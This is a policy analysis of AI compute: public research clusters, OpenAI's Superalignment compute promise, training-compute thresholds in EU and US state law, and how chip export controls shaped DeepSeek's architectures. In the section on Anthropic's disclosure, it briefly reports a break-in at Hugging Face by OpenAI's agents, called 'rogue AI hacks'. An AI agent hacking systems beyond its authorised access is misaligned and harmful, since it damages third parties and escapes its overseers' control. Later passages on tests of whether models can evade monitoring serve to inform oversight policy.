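The UK's AI Research Resource is newer and has more modern chips. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government. If each chip ran at the speed assumed for an H100, the whole machine would take about 17 months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Cambridge has a smaller system, Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and has added another called Zenith. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government would spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030 and expand the resource twentyfold.

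Researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies can use the machines for free, according to the *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry. Tests of new algorithms are explicitly welcome on the Gateway route. The government has reserved other rounds for its own priorities, including one for AI in science (*AIRR Compute Opportunity*, 2025). It doesn't appear to publish how much of the computing power is for safety or for alternative architectures. DSIT is also looking for a site for a supercomputer with mixed hardware, which could eventually suit a wider range of designs.

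The EU has "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for their users. A comparison by the UC CalCompute Coalition, an American advocacy group, lists 15 of them by 2026, with free access for researchers. The €7 billion budget it gives for 2021–2027 covers the EU's wider supercomputing programme, so it doesn't measure capacity for AI. There seems to be no public breakdown by safety research or architecture either.

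California's CalCompute exists mainly as a plan. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The UC CalCompute Coalition said in spring 2026 that the consortium couldn't form until the legislature provided money, so CalCompute had no capacity or users to report. Its rules were also still open. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027 and must recommend who may use the cluster and for what, according to the statute on CounselStack. Someone who wanted time reserved for safer designs could therefore ask for it before other users had a claim on the machines.

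### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Companies have far more computing power than these schemes, so a small change in how they divide it could matter more. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to four years of work on aligning superintelligence. Its new Superalignment team was to do most of this work.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while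 another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. A later investigation by the *New Yorker*, as reported by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

Exactly what OpenAI had promised is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If the last was the plan, even the *New Yorker*'s figure would have been on schedule. The announcement also said many teams would contribute to the goal, so OpenAI could have counted other teams' work toward its promise.

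The phrase "secured to date" weakened the promise further, because it tied the 20% to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had spread that amount evenly over four years, at 5% of its 2023 computing power each year, while its total computing power tripled annually, the fourth year's share would have been less than 0.2% of the total. OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

These ambiguities would make a formal breach hard to prove, especially since the four years don't end until July 2027. But OpenAI broke up the team in 2024, and none of Kahn's sources thought it had received the promised resources, so OpenAI probably didn't keep the promise as the team understood it. A promise of a set number of GPU-hours each quarter, with an outside auditor, would have been much easier to enforce.

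The extra computing power probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's architecture. The team worked with the same kinds of model as the rest of the company, so it would have spent most of that power on experiments with transformers. Work on weight-sparse transformers could have been an exception, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. With 10^24 operations, or roughly 700,000 H100-hours, researchers could train a sparse model about as able as an ordinary one trained with 10^21 to 10^22. That would help them find out whether the circuits stay simple in larger models, even if OpenAI never sold a sparse model.

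### More designs, or more transformers?

How academics use their current computers suggests that public computing power will mostly support more work on the dominant design. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70–80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% pretrained language models or other models from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments, but these could include larger fine-tuning jobs.

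NAIRR's rules also favour familiar work. According to Dahan, reviewers look for readiness and near-term progress, and applicants often make the mistake of not showing experience at a similar scale. Projects must use up their allocation within 12 months. These are sensible ways to avoid wasting scarce computing time, but a team that has fine-tuned transformers for years can meet them more easily than one with an untried architecture.

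The best evidence for the other side is Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton developed and some companies now use alongside attention. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reproducing the 2.8-billion-parameter version would take about 7,100 H100-hours, which would fit within one Gateway allocation. Academics can therefore take a design far enough for companies to notice it. But Gu and Dao developed Mamba before NAIRR or the UK scheme opened, so a lack of public computing power doesn't always prevent the first demonstration of a design.

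The bigger gap may come afterwards, when researchers have to show that the design still works with tens of billions of parameters. A million H100-hours would be enough for a serious test and would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour. Public schemes could support more new designs by giving a few projects this much computing time, but many smaller projects would then get nothing.

A wider range of designs wouldn't necessarily be safer. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues used Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to train a 3.5-billion-parameter model with recurrent depth. Public computing power is supposed to make such departures from the standard transformer possible, but this one was also a step towards the latent reasoning that many safety researchers want companies to avoid. If the organisers of a scheme want safer alternatives, they have to ask for them. The UK AISI did so in its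 call for alignment research, and one of the 60 projects it chose was LawZero's Scientist AI.

NAIRR publishes a list of its projects with information about their allocations, so an analyst could sort the GPU-hours by the kind of model each team trained. Hours would be more informative than project counts, because one large training run can use as many hours as hundreds of small studies. Even if most of the hours went to transformers, the scheme might have made a few new designs possible.

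To find out whether public computing power widens the range of AI designs, NSF could compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed out. If 15% of the winners and 5% of the others went on to train a new architecture, the computing time would probably have widened the range. If both groups did so equally often, but the winners published more studies of transformers, the computing time would mostly have supported the dominant design. NSF already has the reviews it would need to identify the two groups. It would also have to follow the new designs for several years to learn whether any company adopted one. And it would have to test whether they were easier to monitor than transformers.

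## Calculation: how training-compute thresholds treat different designs

Several governments also have laws that place extra duties on developers whose AI models exceed a threshold of training compute. None of these laws requires a particular design, but designs differ in how much ability they get from each operation. A threshold may therefore cover a model of one design but miss an equally capable model of another.

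### The thresholds and what counts towards them

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

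The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a frontier-AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.)

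President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a dangerous organism. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts besides pretraining | Status in December 2026 |
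|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Fine-tuning and making synthetic data | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Largely follows California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Post-training, but not making synthetic data | Revoked |

### Sparse and dense models

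DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. With the same total size and the same data, it would need

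6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The mixture of experts uses a third of the EU threshold, and the dense model exceeds it six times over. Both are below California's.

This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the dense model would almost certainly be more capable. A fairer comparison is between V3 and a dense model of equal ability. If that dense model needs four times as much computation as V3, it uses 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's presumption applies to it but not to V3. If it needs less than about three times as much, both models are below the threshold.

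Better data or better training methods have the same effect as sparsity, so a compute threshold favours efficiency in general. Developers already want efficient models, and an efficient design may be no easier to understand. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are easier to interpret but far less efficient. They need 100 to 1,000 times the computation, so matching an ordinary model trained with 10^23 FLOP would take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The ordinary model would barely count as general-purpose under the EU guidelines, while the more interpretable one would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The rule therefore puts the burden on the wrong model, although a developer could contest the presumption and nobody has announced plans to train a weight-sparse model of this size.

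Compute thresholds also ignore where a model does its reasoning. If a model with 100 layers runs 50 of them twice, it does about 50% more computation per token, and the rules treat it like an ordinary model with 150 layers. Two models with equal training compute get the same treatment even if one writes out its reasoning and the other keeps it in internal states. (The EU's reporting duties might reveal the difference, but only for models the rules already cover.)

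Training-compute thresholds also don't account for autonomy. In a post written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI points out that software such as Claude Code makes a model far more useful without adding to its training compute.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed predictions of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Regulators typically count only the student's training, although training the teacher may have used most of the computation behind the student's abilities.

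Suppose a student model with 50 billion active parameters learns from a teacher model with 500 billion, and both train on 15 trillion tokens. If each token takes two operations per active parameter to predict and six to train on, the student's total training compute depends heavily on which operations a regulator counts.

| Computation included | Total FLOP | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.5 × 10^24 | Below |
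| Also the teacher's predictions for the student | 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |
| Also the teacher's own training | 6.45 × 10^25 | Above |

A developer can also have the teacher write text for the student to learn from. The EU does count the computation used to make such synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, that computation came to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. So two ways of passing on much the same knowledge may produce different compute totals. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering some models distilled from frontier models, even if the student's own training was below the threshold.

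Other contributions are harder to count. For example, Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules. The threshold rules also generally leave out the computation used for reward models.

### A little reasoning training goes a long way

The presumption in the EU's Act made more sense when lawmakers drafted it, because pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute. It makes less sense now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o further, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On difficult competition mathematics, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI's compute estimates are guesses,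 and some of the gain came from letting o1 use more compute to answer each question.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from V3, is a cleaner example. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much computation as pretraining, or roughly 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding V3's total brings it to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the EU threshold.

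Simply adding up training compute can therefore rank models in the wrong order. A model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and no reasoning training is above the threshold. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, plus another 10% for reasoning training, is just below it but would probably be much better at science and mathematics.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, and the acceleration came at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. Companies were also making other improvements, so the timing alone doesn't establish that reasoning training was the cause. If reasoning training comes to use most of the total training compute, as Epoch AI thought it might, further gains may take much more compute than the early ones did.

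### Exchanging training for thinking time

A model can also make up for less training by thinking longer when someone uses it, and training thresholds don't count that computation. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". If extra inference is cheaper than extra training, developers can stay below a threshold and spend the savings on longer answers.

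Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team had proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP, and ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 would exceed the 10^24 limit on training, and the reasoning training for R1-Zero would exceed the limit on post-training.

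Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with estimates of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI, then took the ten best results at each level of training and inference. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

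Both figures agree with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI that a developer could save about 90% of training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Their estimate was not specific to reasoning models.

The token count also overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If both models follow the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the one trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters. It can therefore use 14 times as many tokens as the larger model with only about 4.5 times as much computation.

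Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model answers. Suppose the larger model answers a question in 1,000 tokens and the smaller one takes 14,400. The smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 operations in training but uses about 2 × 10^15 more on each answer, so it uses more compute overall after about 4.4 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within weeks, so it would do better to train the larger model. The smaller model is the better choice for someone who wants a few thousand answers to dangerous questions, which is a problem for a rule meant to prevent catastrophic misuse.

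This exchange has a limit. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, though newer models could usually use more tokens before levelling off. At the rate above, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27, and it would probably stop improving long before it had used that many. So in his first argument, Ord is right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size.

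The rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI trained the larger of its two gpt-oss models with about nine times as much compute as the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, extra thinking improved the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test for agents, the smaller model gained more. Each comparison uses only two settings per model, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

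The underlying data have other weaknesses. The tests mostly cover subjects with easily checked answers, such as science and mathematics, and they don't measure what happens when someone generates many answers and selects the best. The estimates of training compute are also often poor. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models have no estimate. An error of that size is larger than the tenfold difference in training whose effect Ruiloba Portilla was trying to estimate, although averaging several models should help somewhat.

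Ord's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could run a model for a long time on each problem, train a new model of similar size to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. The new model would need little extra inference when people used it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a similar way. The EU would count the compute used to generate synthetic data for this purpose, but California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

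There is only circumstantial evidence that companies do this on a large scale. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though averaging the same data differently gives 27 or even 32,000. Cheaper inference makes the loop more affordable, but companies want cheaper inference for their customers anyway.

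### Anthropic's disclosure

Training-compute thresholds can miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they are not frontier models under California's definition, even though some of them advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning.

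In the same forum thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. He now thinks some of them used less than 10^26, but that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded that. If at least one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, even though the duties attached to frontier models don't apply to many of its models.

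IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the hack. Even a lower threshold might not have covered it, because most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

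Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes that its training is more efficient and that more of its models fall between the two thresholds. This makes the proposal more credible than the advice companies usually give on regulating their competitors. It also suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider the duties expensive enough to try to avoid them.

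### Has a threshold changed anyone's design?

No leading developer appears to have said that it changed a model's architecture to stay below a legal threshold. Mixtures of experts benefit from the rules, but Google researchers had built one with more than a trillion parameters by early 2021, before any of these thresholds existed. The design could also save DeepSeek and other companies a great deal of money with or without regulation.

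A rough calculation shows why a threshold is unlikely to influence a large company. Suppose compliance takes ten specialists at $500,000 a year each, plus $2 million for outside testing. These are invented figures, but $7 million a year is a generous allowance for duties that mostly involve testing and reporting. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the final training runs would cost:

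| Training compute | Cost of computation | $7 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million | 150% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 50% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 5% |

Failed experiments and researchers' salaries usually cost more than the final run, so the true shares are lower. SB 53's revenue requirement further reduces the burden, since $7 million is at most 1.4% of the revenue of any company subject to its heavier duties.

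Suppose a more efficient design reduces a training run from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 0.9 × 10^26. The developer saves about $83 million on computation and up to $7 million on compliance, so it would adopt the design even if there were no law. Near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same proportional reduction saves about $8 million on computation, and avoiding compliance costs nearly doubles the benefit. If any developer has changed a design because of a threshold, it is more likely to be a small company near the EU threshold than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

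Researchers could test for this behaviour by checking whether unusually many training runs end just below a threshold, much as economists check whether unusually many people report incomes just below a tax limit. Public data aren't yet precise enough for this, because estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of up to 30 in either direction. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The test would become possible if companies published their training compute, as Ritchie proposes.

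### The case for a rough filter

Despite these problems, Epoch AI and its co-writers don't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and an auditor can check the total afterwards. The number is also comparable across companies, and the developers who spend the most on compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models. On this view, a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, not rank them.

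If that is its purpose, the threshold should be fairly low, because a dangerous model that stays below it may get no outside scrutiny, whereas a harmless model that exceeds it only requires some testing by its developer. The EU's rules and Anthropic's proposal are consistent with this reasoning. The EU also lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission add models that the threshold misses, so its rules depend less on setting the threshold correctly.

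A threshold also has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 provide about as much improvement as tripling the compute. If he is right, a threshold would have to drop by two-thirds to keep covering models of the same ability. But he thinks that even after such a gain, a developer would need about 10^26 FLOP to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0. A training run of that size would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for more than nine months, which would be hard to hide from a government that monitors large computing clusters. Compute limits may therefore still work for the strongest current models, even if they no longer work for last year's models.

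### Other ways to decide which models to regulate

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss reflects better training methods as well as extra compute. But it reflects little of what reinforcement learning adds, according to figures from Kaplan reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

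Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be harder to align. A compute threshold that covered only pretraining would create the same incentive. This is perhaps the clearest way a badly designed rule could change the AI paradigm for the worse. Including reinforcement learning in the total, as California does, reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it, because an operation used for reasoning may still add more ability than one used for pretraining.

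Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the published capability scores came from different test settings, so they aren't yet a fair basis for legal limits. Capability tests also happen only after a developer has paid for at least part of the training. Their advantage is that they treat efficient and inefficient models of equal ability alike. A test for evading monitoring would also favour designs that are easy to oversee, which no compute threshold does.

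A regulator could also adjust the threshold to account for compute used at inference. On some tests, reasoning models have matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute, which might justify a threshold ten times lower for them. But the advantage differs between tasks, and users partly decide how much compute a model uses to answer. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is easier to apply because the developer controls how much compute post-training uses.

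Rules can apply to companies rather than models. This makes distillation less of a problem, since the teacher and the student often belong to the same company, and it covers models used only internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up could build a very capable model before it sold anything.

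California may soon go further. On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit how much compute large developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also require them to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

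Such a limit would cover distillation, failed experiments and reinforcement learning without anyone having to assign them to a particular model. Its effect on safer designs would depend on how work on them is classified. If developing a more interpretable architecture counts as reducing risk, a company could use compute for it without reducing its allowance for more capable systems. If it counts as ordinary research and development, a design that needs 100 times as much compute would become even harder to justify.

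## Before and after: chip export controls and the design of Chinese models

A government can also limit developers' computing power by stopping them from buying chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have since published some of the world's most efficient language models. Many people conclude that the chip shortage led to this efficiency. If they are right, restricting developers' access to chips can change how they build AI, although in this case nobody was trying to make AI safer.

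### The controls and their purpose

The official purpose of the export controls is national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), officials wanted to keep the US lead in advanced chips, slow China's progress, and counter Chinese policies that put commercial technology to military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, gave a similar reason for its latest rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

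The controls therefore fail the test of motive, since the officials weren't choosing between AI designs. An unintended effect would still matter, because it would mean a government can influence design without writing a rule about it. A government could also, without noticing, push developers towards systems that are harder to monitor.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. The rule combined a limit on arithmetic speed with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months, according to the think tank IFP, before BIS blocked it in October 2023. BIS also dropped the link-speed test that month and added a limit on performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia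 then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has more memory.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). Under President Trump the government has both tightened and loosened the controls. It told Nvidia in April 2025 that the company would need a licence for the H20, according to Caixin Global (2025), but by August had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case.

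By then, Beijing was restricting imports too. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026 but had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

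On 19 November 2026 BIS restricted renting as well. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). That amount is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster 2.7 times as large.

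### Memory, links and supply

A chip's memory limits how large a model it can hold and how much text the model can work with at once. A large model has to be spread over many chips that exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters too. The total supply of chips limits how much arithmetic a company can do, however good each chip is.

Nvidia's chips for China differ in which of these they restrict:

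| Chip | Arithmetic, trillion 16-bit operations a second | Memory | Memory speed | Links within a machine | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Legal for part of 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Legal from late 2023, interrupted in 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | By individual licence since January 2026 |

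For training a language model, the H800's only disadvantage compared with the H100 was that it took 2.25 times as long to send the same data to another chip in the same machine. (This assumes a speed of 400 gigabytes a second for the H800. The Congressional Research Service gives the same speed but says it was reduced from 600, which is the speed of the older A100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 for the H800.) The controls didn't slow communication between chips in different machines, which runs over an ordinary data-centre network at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

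CSET points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link-speed test. When BIS dropped the test, the H20 got full-speed links again. Chinese engineers had to adapt to one set of limits in 2023 and almost the opposite set a year later, which makes it hard for any one limit to shape a design for long.

### How DeepSeek saved memory

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that they had "carefully aligned" each design decision with the limits of their hardware.

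One of those limits was memory. A transformer stores "keys" and "values" for every token it has processed. Attention uses the keys to find relevant tokens, and the values hold the information it takes from them. Storing them in a cache saves the model from recalculating them for each new token, but the cache grows with the text, and the chip has to keep reading it. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, compresses all of a layer's keys and values for a token into one short vector. The model learns during training how to compress them and use the result.

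V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each:

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B saves memory in an older way, by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values. It stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each in 126 layers:

(8 + 8) × 128 × 126 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up about 9 GB and Llama's takes 66 GB. If an 80 GB chip held nothing but caches, it could fit eight of V3's but only one of Llama's.

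That ratio of 7.3 somewhat overstates how much DeepSeek's method saves, because Llama has twice as many layers. If V3 kept its 61 layers but used Llama's method, it would need about 250,000 bytes per token, so the compression itself saves a factor of about 3.6.

### How DeepSeek saved arithmetic and communication

Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, because V3 is a mixture of experts with only 37 billion active parameters. Such a design is an obvious way to get more from a small number of chips.

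Mixture of experts is a less obvious response to the H800 itself. That chip had full arithmetic speed but slow links to other chips. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic at the expense of more communication, because each token has to reach whichever chips hold its experts. It also needs more memory. At one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, V3 fills at least nine 80 GB chips, while a dense model that did the same arithmetic would fit on one. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* lists mixture of experts among the designs that benefit from faster memory.

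DeepSeek reduced the communication by limiting each token to at most four machines. In most layers, V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which could otherwise be on eight different machines. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and faster links inside the machine then carry it to the right chips, so the limit halves the worst-case network traffic.

This rule mainly deals with the network between machines, which is just as slow for American companies, so it is less of an adaptation to the controls than it looks. It would work at least as well on H100s, whose faster internal links could do more of the forwarding. DeepSeek dropped the rule in its next generation of models, after reorganising how it divided the work among chips.

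The H800's slow links more directly affected how DeepSeek trained V3. Developers often split the calculation of a single layer across several chips in one machine, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek avoided this because the links were too slow. It also had its chips handle two small batches at once, so that they could transfer one batch's data while doing calculations for the other. Both are scheduling decisions that don't change the kind of model produced.

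DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and the data that chips have to exchange.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how fast a model like V3 could generate text if communication were the only bottleneck. The limit is 67 tokens a second over an ordinary network that carries 50 gigabytes a second, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, in which 72 chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second. No real system reaches these theoretical limits, but they suggest that the ban on Nvidia's newest systems handicaps Chinese mixture-of-experts models far more than the H800's slower links did.

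### From compressed to sparse attention

Compression makes each stored token smaller, but ordinary attention still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, with sparse attention. A small scoring network that needs little compute first selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism processes only those.

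V4 combines both ideas (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Some layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then select the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. On a million-token text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. If V3.2 stores about as much per token as V3 did, the cache shrinks from 70 GB to 7 GB.

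DeepSeek says it made these changes because long reasoning, long documents and agents that work for hours use a lot of computing resources, which is a problem for every developer. Its introduction to V4 doesn't mention export controls. DeepSeek also stores V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic. It says future chips could make that arithmetic a third more efficient.

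### Other Chinese designs

Other Chinese companies went further and replaced most of the attention layers with linear attention or related methods. Linear attention, like Mamba, updates a fixed-size summary instead of storing every token separately. MiniMax used it in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01, released in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released in September and October 2025, used related methods in three of every four layers. Moonshot reported that this cut the cache by up to 75%, as expected when only a quarter of the layers keep an ordinary cache. Alibaba then used the approach in its much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

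MiniMax had already gone back to full attention in every layer with its M2 model, released in October 2025. Its engineers explained that linear attention had done worse on multi-step reasoning in large models and that its software was immature. Chinese companies were still short of advanced chips at the time, so the shortage can't have been decisive.

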